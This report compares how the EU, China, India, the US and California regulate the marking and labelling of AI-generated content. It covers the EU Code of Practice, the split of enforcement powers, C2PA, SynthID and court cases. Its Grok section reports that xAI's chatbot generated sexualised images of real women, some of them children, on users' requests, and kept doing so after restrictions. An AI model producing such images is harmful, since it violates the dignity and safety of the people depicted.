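Article 50 doesn't specify a marking technique, and a provider may use a single one if it is good enough. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, is more specific. According to the Commission, six independent experts led the drafting, and over 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments took part.

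Section 1 of the Code applies to providers, who commit to combining digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, as Cuatrecasas explains. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, summarises the other commitments. Providers must make the marks as hard to remove as they can and offer a detection tool whose results ordinary people can understand. They must also test the marks and the tool before a system goes on the market. The Code encourages but does not require them to add a button that puts a visible label on the output.

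Section 2 is for deployers. They must place their label or icon where people will notice it at once, normally inside the content itself, unless the website or app can display it on top. The EU has designed an optional icon in three variants. Deployers also commit to internal procedures in proportion to their size and resources. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption for reviewed text.

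The Code has no section on platforms' role in hosting other people's content. A social media company that signs Section 1 makes commitments about its own AI tools, but not about AI videos that its users upload from elsewhere.

### What a signature changes

A company can sign either section or both, but it can't pick individual commitments within a section. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) states that signing is voluntary and that declining to sign is not an offence. Article 50 applies whether or not a company signs.

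When an authority checks a company that has signed the Code, it will concentrate on whether the company has done what the Code requires. A company that hasn't signed must show that its own methods satisfy the law, and should compare them point by point with the Code in a "gap analysis". It can also expect more requests for information and access. If an authority fines a signatory, it may lower the fine because of the steps the company took under the Code.

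The Commission promotes signing the code as a "legally certain" way of showing compliance, which slightly overstates its legal effect. A recital in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". In particular, following one doesn't create a presumption of conformity, under which the law would treat a company as compliant until someone showed otherwise. A signatory can expect an easier inspection, but an authority could still find that the company had broken Article 50.

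The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the providers' section and 219 the deployers' section, so 56 had signed both. The providers' signatories include most of the best-known AI developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. The deployers' signatories are more varied and include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, Greek news sites and Balkan offices of the advertising agency McCann.

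Amazon, Apple, Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok, its parent ByteDance and xAI were not on the list. Several of them run widely used image or video generators, and xAI develops Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X. Companies that haven't signed may comply by other means, and they can sign at any time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft had signed only as providers. They must still label any deepfakes they publish in their own advertising, but they haven't promised to follow the Code's method for doing so.

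Meta's signature is the most surprising. In 2025 it refused to sign a different EU code, on general-purpose AI models, complaining that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", while xAI accepted only that code's safety and security chapter, as Euronews (2025) reported. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the new code as continuing the labelling Meta began in 2024. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, similarly linked Google's decision to its existing SynthID watermark and its work on C2PA, the standard for signed metadata. Google already had the two layers that the Code calls for, so signing probably required less new work from it than from a company starting from nothing.

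### Who enforces what

Every member state must designate market surveillance authorities to enforce the AI Act nationally, though some were late. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie most chatbots. It also supervises some of the systems built on them.

The Digital Omnibus changed the division of powers between the AI Office and the national authorities. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The change took effect on 2 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*). The AI Office now has exclusive competence over an AI system if the system and its underlying general-purpose model come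 from the same company or corporate group. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems within very large platforms and search engines. This means that national authorities can't run their own cases against the same provider under the AI Act.

| Situation | Who must act | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|
| An AI lab's own chatbot makes a picture | The lab marks it | AI Office |
| A firm's tool, built on an unrelated company's model, makes a picture | The firm marks it | National authority |
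| An AI feature inside a very large platform makes a picture | The feature's provider marks it | AI Office |
| An unrelated business publishes a deepfake | The business labels it | National authority |
| An EU institution publishes a deepfake | The institution labels it | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Deepfakes spread on a very large platform | The platform reduces the systemic risk | Commission, under the DSA |

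The AI Office's exclusive competence does not cover AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, certain high-risk systems, or AI that police, border authorities, courts and some financial institutions use, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. National or specialist authorities remain responsible for those.

The Omnibus also extended the deadline for the marking duty to 2 December for providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had to comply from the start, and deployers got no extra time to begin labelling deepfakes.

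### Three products

The AI Office and national authorities can be responsible for different uses of the same chatbot. If a large lab builds a chatbot on a model it trained itself, the lab must mark the chatbot's text and pictures, and only the AI Office can take action if it doesn't. If a furniture company in Spain then uses the chatbot to make a video of a celebrity praising its sofas, the company is a deployer and must add a visible label, which a national authority is responsible for checking. If the lab's own marketing department made the same video, the case would go to the AI Office, which also oversees deployers in the provider's corporate group. A customer who makes a similar video as a joke for friends has no duty to label it, so neither authority has a labelling duty to enforce against that customer.

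The second product is an image tool that a ten-person firm builds on another company's model and sells under its own name. The firm is the provider and has to make sure its pictures carry a mark. It may rely on a mark the model already adds, but the European Commission still holds the firm responsible for showing that the result complies. If the firm's software deletes the metadata when it resizes each picture, the firm has to fix that. Article 50 doesn't apply directly to the model's maker, but the Commission encourages it to build in marks that firms like this one can use.

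A national authority supervises the small firm's tool, while the AI Office supervises the model under other parts of the Act. If the model's maker bought the firm, the AI Office would take over supervision of the tool, even if the tool's code stayed the same.

The third product is an image generator inside a social platform with 100 million users in the EU. The AI Office has exclusive competence over it, even if the platform licensed the model from someone else. The AI Act requires the generator's provider to mark the images, and the DSA requires the platform to consider the generator's effects on elections and public debate. The European Parliament and Council of the EU made the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for examining such systems.

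The Commission enforces both laws here, but it can use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. This protects companies from investigators who request documents for one purpose and use them for another. However, officials could have to request the same evidence about an image generator twice.

### The case for dividing the power

The EU's institutions defend the arrangement mainly on the grounds of certainty and proportion. A company that sells in every member state faces one definition of a deepfake, one marking duty and one Code. The European Commission promises signatories "predictability, legal certainty and trust across all Member States", and warns that companies that don't sign will have their methods assessed "individually by different market surveillance authorities". The Commission is therefore offering the Code as protection from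 a feature of the federated system itself. This is a fair description of the arrangement, since common rules and a common Code make it easier for companies to deal with many enforcers.

Proportionality explains many of the exemptions. People making joke videos, newspapers with an editor and film directors have lighter duties than companies that run public image generators. About half of the Code's signatories at the end of July were small, young companies, which suggests that smaller firms can also comply with it. It may also mean that they wanted guidance on what to do.

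One argument for national enforcement is that some questions require local knowledge. Whether a fake speech is evidently satire depends on who the politician is and what the audience already knows, so an official in Vilnius is better placed than an official in Brussels to judge a Lithuanian joke. For similar reasons, the Omnibus leaves certain systems in specialist fields with the regulators that already supervise those fields.

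Defenders can also argue that no single body can dictate what people may publish. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, wrote the law. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission assessed it together with the AI Board, on which the member states sit. National authorities deal with most of the people who publish deepfakes professionally, and courts can overrule them. Article 50 also concerns disclosure, and the Commission instructs authorities to decide whether a deepfake is illegal under the relevant laws, whether or not it is labelled. Article 50 doesn't allow an official to remove a correctly labelled satire because they dislike it.

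The EU's arrangement differs from China's, where the CAC leads on both the rules and their enforcement. It also adds complexity, as the sofa advertisement shows.

### Are the duties too vague to follow?

Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues argued in *Transparency as Architecture* (March 2026) that providers couldn't tell from Article 50 whether they were complying. The Act requires marks to be robust and reliable but doesn't define either word or specify how to measure them. It refers to technical standards that weren't ready. It also excuses what isn't technically feasible but doesn't specify who decides what is feasible, or when.

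They tested the duty on two uses of AI, synthetic data and automated fact-checking. Developers generate synthetic data to train other AI systems. If most of the training pictures carry a watermark, the new system may learn the watermark as part of the subject. In automated fact-checking, an AI system drafts a verdict, an editor changes it and the system revises it again. After a few rounds, nobody can cleanly separate the human words from the machine's. They argued that the exemption for standard editing doesn't help, because such a system also judges whether claims are true.

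The Commission's guidelines and the Code have since resolved part of this. Schmitt and colleagues read Article 50(2) as requiring both a human-readable and a machine-readable mark, but the Commission requires only the machine-readable one from providers. It also doesn't ask them to record a file's full history, and it treats mixed human and AI work as AI content, so nobody has to identify which parts a person made. Synthetic data that passes between machines without any person seeing it probably falls outside the duty. The Code now gives providers of ordinary image generators a reasonably clear list of things to do.

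The objection still holds for text. The guidelines define reliability in words and set no minimum detection rate, so a provider whose detector misses one AI text in ten can't tell from them whether that is acceptable. Souverain compared the main ways of watermarking language models in 2025 and found none that met all four of the Act's criteria. Researchers had barely begun to work out what interoperability would mean for text watermarks. The guidelines let providers use their own watermark detectors until common ones exist, provided these work with other companies' detectors, which may be difficult without a common standard. Most disputes about text will depend on what "technically feasible" means, and no court has ruled on it yet.

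China's fixed format is easier to check, but companies can satisfy it with plain, editable metadata. The EU set a more ambitious goal and left companies less sure whether they have reached it.

### Is the system itself centralising?

Critics of central control might also ask how federated the EU still is. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the Omnibus as bringing "stronger, centralized enforcement". The Commission's original proposal, which appears in a Council of the EU document, included "centralising oversight" of a large number of AI systems in the AI Office.

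The EU supervises the most important sources of AI content centrally. The big labs' chatbots and the AI tools inside very large platforms probably produce much of the AI content that Europeans see, and the AI Office alone now supervises how it is marked. The Office is part of the Commission, which also enforces the DSA against the same platforms, wrote the guidelines and helped to judge the Code adequate. The AI Office can demand documents, enter business premises, order changes and impose fines.

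The reasons for this are practical. If Grok or ChatGPT failed to mark its images, 27 national investigations of the same software would waste effort and might reach different conclusions. Many smaller states would also struggle to hire people who could examine such systems. A national authority that suspects a violation can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office must reply within four months that it will act or explain why it won't. If the Office declines, the national authority seems unable to open its own case against the provider.

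The AI Office faces limits that the CAC's own rules don't impose on the CAC. Before it finds a violation, it must tell the company its preliminary findings, and the company has a right to defend itself and see much of the file. The Office must publish its final decisions, with the names of the parties and any penalty. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Most of these protections are for the company under investigation. A journalist who thinks the Office has been too lenient with a platform can complain to the Office, but these safeguards don't give outsiders a comparable right to see the file.

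After the Omnibus, which authority enforces the EU's rules depends less on geography than on who built the AI system and who is using it. EU authorities oversee the largest providers, while national authorities oversee smaller providers and most deployers. A national government that wanted to misuse labelling rules against its critics would therefore have little power over the major AI services, but it might have more influence over the authority that decides whether a local newspaper's satire needs a label.

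## Voluntary control by AI companies and platforms

AI companies began marking their output before European or American law required it. Google introduced its SynthID watermark in 2023, and OpenAI began adding signed records to its images in 2024, about two years before the EU's marking duty took effect. Where no such duty exists, a company can drop its marks or rewrite its labelling policy without breaking the law. What viewers can find out then depends on companies' shared standards and individual policies.

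### C2PA and its trust list

The main shared standard, C2PA, is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops it. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. The coalition is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared technology projects. Any company can use the standard without joining the coalition or paying a licence fee.

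Suppose a designer asks an AI service for a picture of a flooded street, then adds a photograph of a car in an editing program. The AI service attaches a signed record that AI made the picture, and may get a signed time-stamp from an outside service. When the designer adds the car, the editing program creates a new record that lists both pictures as "ingredients" and signs it with its own key.

The editing program's certificate may have expired by the time software checks the finished picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard, explains that a time-stamp can show the certificate was still valid at signing. But the software can't fully verify the AI picture's history without the original file. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, it can confirm only that the editing program checked the AI picture's record when the designer used that picture.

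The software also has to know which signatures to trust. C2PA publishes a trust list of certification authorities, the organisations that issue signing certificates. Any authority that meets the coalition's certificate policy can join the list, according to C2PA (2025). A company that wants a trusted signature for its image generator goes through three steps:

1. It applies to C2PA's conformance programme, which evaluates the product and has the company sign a legal agreement.
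2. If the product passes, the programme adds it to a public list of conforming products.
3. The company gets a certificate from a listed authority, which sets its own fee and may ask for technical evidence, such as proof from the device's hardware.

The certificate shows an "assurance level", which reflects how much scrutiny the product passed. C2PA calls its requirements stringent, but the programme at first let companies declare their own compliance. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) attributes this to the complexity of auditing and the wish to launch quickly.

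C2PA also says that faking its records is infeasible, because a forger would have to break modern cryptography. But someone can get a valid signature on a misleading photograph by photographing a deepfake on a screen with an approved camera.

### SynthID

Google DeepMind makes SynthID, a family of watermarks for images, video, sound and text. Rijo reports in *Explaining SynthID* (2026) that a matching detector can still find the mark after someone crops, compresses or screenshots the file.

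Nvidia adopted SynthID in 2025. OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs followed in 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* (2026). By July, Massin was also naming Apple as a partner. OpenAI's decision was the most significant because it competes directly with Google and the two had previously used incompatible watermarks. In May, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would add SynthID to its images. The company extended this to audio at the end of July. No regulator had ordered OpenAI and Google to use the same watermark.

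Google counts more than 180 billion items with a SynthID mark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Like the CAC's count for China, this figure doesn't show what share of AI content carries a mark.

Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a standalone public detector on 7 October. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reported that it covered four companies at launch. If the detector finds nothing, the picture may be a photograph or may come from one of the many generators that don't use SynthID. OpenAI's own checking tool likewise gives no conclusion when it finds no mark.

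Each company decides for itself how to balance security against outside scrutiny. Google bars bulk queries to its checker. This presumably makes it harder for a forger to test thousands of altered copies until one passes, but it also prevents a researcher from checking thousands of posts. OpenAI, by contrast, lets developers connect its checker to their own software.

### Platforms' own labels

Platforms decide which content to label, what evidence they need and where the label goes. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite the survey *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, which found that 18 of 40 platforms labelled AI content in the spring of 2025. They also cite a British parliamentary briefing from January 2026, which found that X had no specific labelling measures apart from Community Notes, which are user-written corrections. When Rijsbosch and colleagues examined X, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube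 later in the year, all four applied some labels automatically.

A platform can revise its own rules quickly, as Meta did with its AI label in 2024. It introduced a "Made with AI" label that April as part of a shift from removing AI content to disclosing it, according to PPC Land (2026). Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs they had only retouched. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu for content that people had only edited with AI. The changes made the label fairer to photographers, but viewers now had to open a menu to learn about the editing, and nobody outside Meta had a formal say in that choice.

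Companies also decide who is responsible for labelling AI content. Google added an AI label setting to five advertising products in July 2026, but in its documentation it made advertisers responsible for disclosure and warned that using the setting didn't guarantee legal compliance. This can leave the decision with people who would rather not disclose. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which posts with AI labels attracted less engagement, so creators who disclose AI use may lose part of their audience.

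### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to develop ways for people to tell whether sounds or pictures came from AI, through provenance records, watermarks or both. The companies also promised tools for checking whether their systems had made a particular file. The promise covered only future systems, left out text and set no deadline. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024.

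The commitments included no outside monitoring and no penalty for breaking them. The companies meant them to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on marking AI content, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Several companies did much of what they had promised, though slowly. OpenAI previewed its public tool for checking images in May 2026, nearly three years after the pledge, and Google's standalone detector came five months later. By then the EU and California had passed laws requiring such tools, so their release can't be attributed to the pledge alone.

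At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They included AI developers such as OpenAI and platforms such as TikTok, Meta and X. The accord covered realistic fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about how to vote. Signatories promised to develop marking and detection tools, look for such fakes on their services, respond proportionately and explain their policies to the public. They did not promise to remove or label every fake they found. Each company applied the commitments it considered relevant and reported on its own progress.

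No outside body could decide whether a company had broken the accord, as an incident in July 2024 showed. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her presidential campaign. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared it without saying that it was a parody. X may not have broken the accord by leaving the video up, because the accord asked companies to protect satire. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed new laws on election deepfakes.

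### What the companies argue

Google and Meta both signed the EU's Code of Practice in July 2026 while warning against additional rules. Massin wrote that more regulatory complexity, "as technical solutions are still evolving", could conflict with Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification. Reinisch warned that "a growing array of different labels and disclosures" would overwhelm people. Neither objected to marking AI content, and both offered to work with regulators on practical methods, which would give the companies' own engineers considerable influence over those methods.

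Engineers can change a standard faster than legislators can change a law. Until the end of 2025, a company could buy a certificate from any authority and ask C2PA to add it to an interim trust list. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026, and new signers had to go through a stricter programme. OpenAI took about ten weeks to extend SynthID from images to audio. California, by contrast, passed its transparency law in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and rewrote it about two months after it took effect in 2026. In the rewritten law's findings, legislators acknowledged that "AI provenance technology is still developing", according to TechInformed, a technology news site.

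Shared standards also work across borders without a treaty. If OpenAI marks a picture, a newspaper in a country with no AI law can check it with the same tool that a newspaper in Paris uses. A small country that wrote its own rules couldn't easily make a foreign AI company follow them.

Supporters of voluntary control add that it gives no state new power over speech. A minister has no legal power to make C2PA distrust a critic's camera. The core standard also doesn't identify the person who made a file, although some groups are developing extensions that would. But private companies still hold power over content under this arrangement. C2PA decides which signers count as trusted, and Google decides who can use its detector and how often.

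### Why the United States leans this way

The First Amendment makes many compulsory labels hard to defend in the United States, because it protects people from laws that force them to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts use three standards for such laws, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law depends on what the speech is about, and the state must then show that it has a compelling reason and has restricted speech no more than necessary. Commercial speech usually gets an intermediate standard. The most lenient standard applies when a law makes a business disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells.

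Kohls sued California on the day Newsom signed the new laws. One of them, AB 2839, restricted deceptive AI content about elections and required parodies to carry a label. The label had to be as large as the largest text in the video, so on Kohls's video it would have filled the screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025.

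The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove some election deepfakes and label others. It also failed in August 2025, but for a different reason. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where X was still arguing in March 2026 that Section 230 protected it. If the ruling stands, Congress could in principle remove this obstacle by amending Section 230, but it can't override the First Amendment with an ordinary law.

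Montana's narrower law requires a disclaimer on AI-made political advertisements that are meant to damage a candidate or party or deceive voters, but only in the 60 days before an election. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that this law too probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her order protects only the two plaintiffs, a former state legislator and his political committee, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

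Duties to disclose facts about an AI product have fared better in court so far. Another California law, AB 2013, requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and xAI argued that this unlawfully compelled it to speak. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal rejected the argument at a preliminary stage in March. But Bernal reviewed the law more closely than courts traditionally review such duties, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

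xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, supports the lenient standard, because the law informs the public about a product and doesn't seem to burden xAI's own speech unduly. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger almost any disclosure law. That would include laws on AI marks, although the case itself concerns training data.

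Congress hasn't passed a general marking law, even though the Constitution would probably allow it to require some embedded marks. Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* also found no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. Companies have therefore had room to set national practice.

### California turns practice into law

California's AI Transparency Act, originally SB 942, requires much of what the leading companies were already doing. An amendment, AB 853, delayed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). SB 1000 then rewrote the Act with immediate effect on 30 September, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

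The act now applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Before the rewrite, it covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. Where technically feasible, providers must embed a mark in the images, video and sound their systems make, but the act doesn't cover text. The mark must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time and the individual file, and it must be extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers must also offer a free checking tool, which may now be another company's.

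SB 1000 dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label. California therefore relies on people or platforms to look for the embedded marks, while China requires a visible notice wherever content might confuse the public.

California's law requires the marks to follow, or work with, widely recognised industry standards, and C2PA is the obvious candidate. Engineers in the C2PA coalition may therefore be able to change how companies meet a legal duty without a vote by the state legislature. This gives the law some of the flexibility companies ask for, but it also lets a private group influence what the law requires in practice.

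The act also covers companies that license an AI system and change it. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee doesn't report that it has done either, the provider must report the licensee to the state's attorney general. But providers have no duty to check what licensees do, so a provider that doesn't check may never have to act.

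AB 853 extended the act to large platforms and makers of recording devices. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data, show it to users and leave it in place, as CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains. The California Legislature also requires cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to include an option to embed a mark in what they record.

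This approach is probably easier to defend in court than the election laws were, because it makes companies attach facts about their own products and doesn't put warnings on political messages. It has also had influence abroad. The experts who led the EU Code's work on marking credited the California law with "an instrumental role" in their negotiations, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

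### Leaving, and complying where it pays

Critics object that a company can abandon a voluntary rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Twitter, now X, left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023, several months after Musk bought the company. Companies can also weaken a safeguard without leaving a code. In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from its AI content but kept the invisible SynthID mark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Chinese law sets conditions on letting users do this, but Google could allow it as a product decision.

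OpenAI's handling of text watermarks is the clearest example of selective compliance. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the company had had a text watermark ready for about a year but hadn't released it. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked text and a rival didn't. OpenAI announced text marking in October 2026, but only in the EU, and said it was doing so to comply with the AI Act. Technical doubts may also have contributed to the delay, since text watermarks are less reliable than image watermarks. Still, OpenAI had marked images for more than two years before the EU required it, whereas it began marking text only after the law applied.

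Defenders of voluntary control reply that reputation, customers and the threat of law keep companies honest. Reputation can work quickly. Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image on 7 July 2026 and withdrew one of its features three days later, after people objected to how it handled photographs from public Instagram accounts. But those people could see what the feature did, whereas hardly anyone notices when a picture lacks an embedded mark, so a company that quietly stops adding one may face no protest.

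Business customers can be more demanding. An advertiser in the EU who publishes a deepfake must label it, which is easier if the supplier marks its output reliably. This gives Google and Meta a commercial reason to mark the content that their advertising tools produce. The maker of a nudify app has a commercial reason not to mark its output, because its customers want a fake that looks real.

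## How quickly safeguards come into use

A common argument for central control is that it brings safeguards into use faster, and the best-known dates seem to support it. China published its labelling measures on 14 March 2025 and applied them on 1 September, 171 days later. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its marking and labelling duties didn't apply until 2 August 2026, 731 days later. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, 853 days after the Act entered into force, to add embedded marks.

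This comparison covers only one of four things that "fast" can mean. Each has its own clock:

- The writing clock runs from the first official proposal to the final text.
- The starting clock runs from the final text to the day it binds companies.
- The compliance clock runs from that day until companies do what the rule requires.
- The emergency clock runs from the first signs of a new harm until somebody stops it.

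The figures of 171 and 731 days both measure the time before safeguards come into use. They are little help in estimating how soon anyone could stop a fake nude that is spreading on a platform today.

### Writing rules and starting them

China's 171 days make it seem faster than it was, because the country already had labelling duties. The first took effect on 1 January 2020, 2,070 days before the 2025 measures applied. The 2025 measures mostly made existing duties more precise, while the AI Act created new duties.

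The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal included a duty to disclose deepfakes, and legislators added the embedded mark during the negotiations. The duties began to apply 1,929 days after the proposal, slightly less time than China took to get from its first labelling duty to a precise one. However, China had the advantage of a vague duty in force throughout, while the EU had none.

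| Rule | Starting clock begins | Applied | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's 2026 amendments on AI content | 10 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 10 |
| China's labelling measures | 14 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 171 |
| AI Act, first bans | 1 August 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 185 |
| US Take It Down Act, platform duties | 19 May 2025 | 19 May 2026 | 365 |
| AI Act, marking and labelling | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 731 |
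| AI Act, marking by systems already on the market | 1 August 2024 | 2 December 2026 | 853 |

The AI Act's figures would be 20 days longer if counted from publication, as China's and India's are. In *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, Faisal (2026) counts eight bans in the EU's first set. Even with those 20 days added, these bans started almost as quickly as China's labels. The EU therefore chose the long wait for marking, presumably because marking requires more engineering than stopping a forbidden practice.

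India's rules took effect in ten days, which is better evidence that central control can be fast. The government amended its own rules, so it didn't need a new act of parliament. But ten days is very little time to build safeguards, so bringing rules into force quickly may just mean that companies take longer to comply afterwards.

Companies also need to know what to build. Chinese companies got the technical standard together with the measures, so they had all 171 days to work from it. For most of the EU's two years, companies knew that a duty was coming but not what would satisfy it, because the Code of Practice came out on 10 June 2026 and the Commission's guidelines on 20 July. A provider launching a new system on 2 August had 53 days to work from the Code and 13 to work from the guidelines. A provider with an older system had 175 days between the Code and the December deadline, almost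 the same as Chinese companies had.

### Getting companies to comply

No regulator can give a date by which compliance was complete. The CAC was still finding labelling failures in April 2026, about seven months after its measures took effect. However, large Chinese platforms had tested the scheme before it became final, so they had done part of the work before the compliance period began.

Companies that want to move quickly can adopt voluntary standards without waiting for a law to pass and take effect. Google introduced SynthID in 2023, the year China's rules on marking AI output took effect, but OpenAI didn't adopt it until May 2026. C2PA dates from 2021, and five years later platforms were still stripping most marks.

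A voluntary standard sets no deadline for companies to join. They may adopt a safeguard early if it suits them, but otherwise wait until the law requires it. OpenAI marked its images about two years before EU law required it to, but marked text only once the law applied.

### Grok, from the first pictures to the first restrictions

The best test so far of how quickly safeguards come into use in an emergency involves Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. Some users had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs since May 2025. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that the requests multiplied after X rolled out picture editing in late December. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

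A 24-hour count around the New Year found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, some of which showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

The response times below start from 31 December 2025, because the trend drew wide attention in the first days of January. Starting from May 2025 would add about eight months to each.

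X first acted on day 9, when it limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers. This did little to stop the pictures because anyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X or the separate Grok app. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that the company announced on day 14 that Grok would no longer undress images of real people. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked users worldwide from editing real people into revealing clothing, but blocked them from generating such images from scratch only where the images were illegal.

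Despite these restrictions, verified X users and people using the separate app could still make such images after the announcement. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok produced sexualised pictures even when users said the subject hadn't consented. X slowed the harm within two weeks, but after five months, in June, people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes.

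### Blocks and orders in Asia

India's IT ministry ordered X on 2 January to report within 72 hours on what it was doing about the images. Japan's Cabinet Office summoned X's local subsidiary on 9 January and asked for improvements, but had received no answer a week later. Japan's AI law relies on cooperation and contains no penalties.

Indonesia went further and blocked Grok on day 10. Malaysia followed a day later. *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026) described them as the first countries to ban access. The Philippines blocked it on day 16 and restored access after five days, once xAI had promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored access after 12 days and Indonesia after 22.

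A block works quickly because the government doesn't need the AI company's cooperation, but it applies in only one country. Users elsewhere could still give Grok a photograph of an Indonesian woman and post the result, so the block protected Indonesians mainly from users in their own country. The governments may have gained more from the bargaining power the blocks gave them. X announced its wider restrictions three days after Malaysia's block, but by then Britain, California and several other places were also pressing it to act, and it is impossible to say which pressure mattered most.

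### Ofcom's investigation

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, moved quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, and X provided one, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

On the same day, the British government said it would bring into force an offence of creating intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament had passed the offence in 2025, months before the scandal, but ministers hadn't yet brought it into force, so it couldn't help the first victims.

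Ofcom's formal case has been much slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists it as open 275 days after the case began. Ofcom was still gathering evidence and hadn't issued a provisional decision. It had narrowed the case to illegal content, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) adds that complaints and reporting also remain in scope. Ofcom aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

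Part of the delay is deliberate, because the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to let the company respond to its provisional findings before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom also ran its own tests in February and March, using accounts its researchers controlled.

The investigation produced one quick result. Ofcom found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, and X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. But the fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the case.

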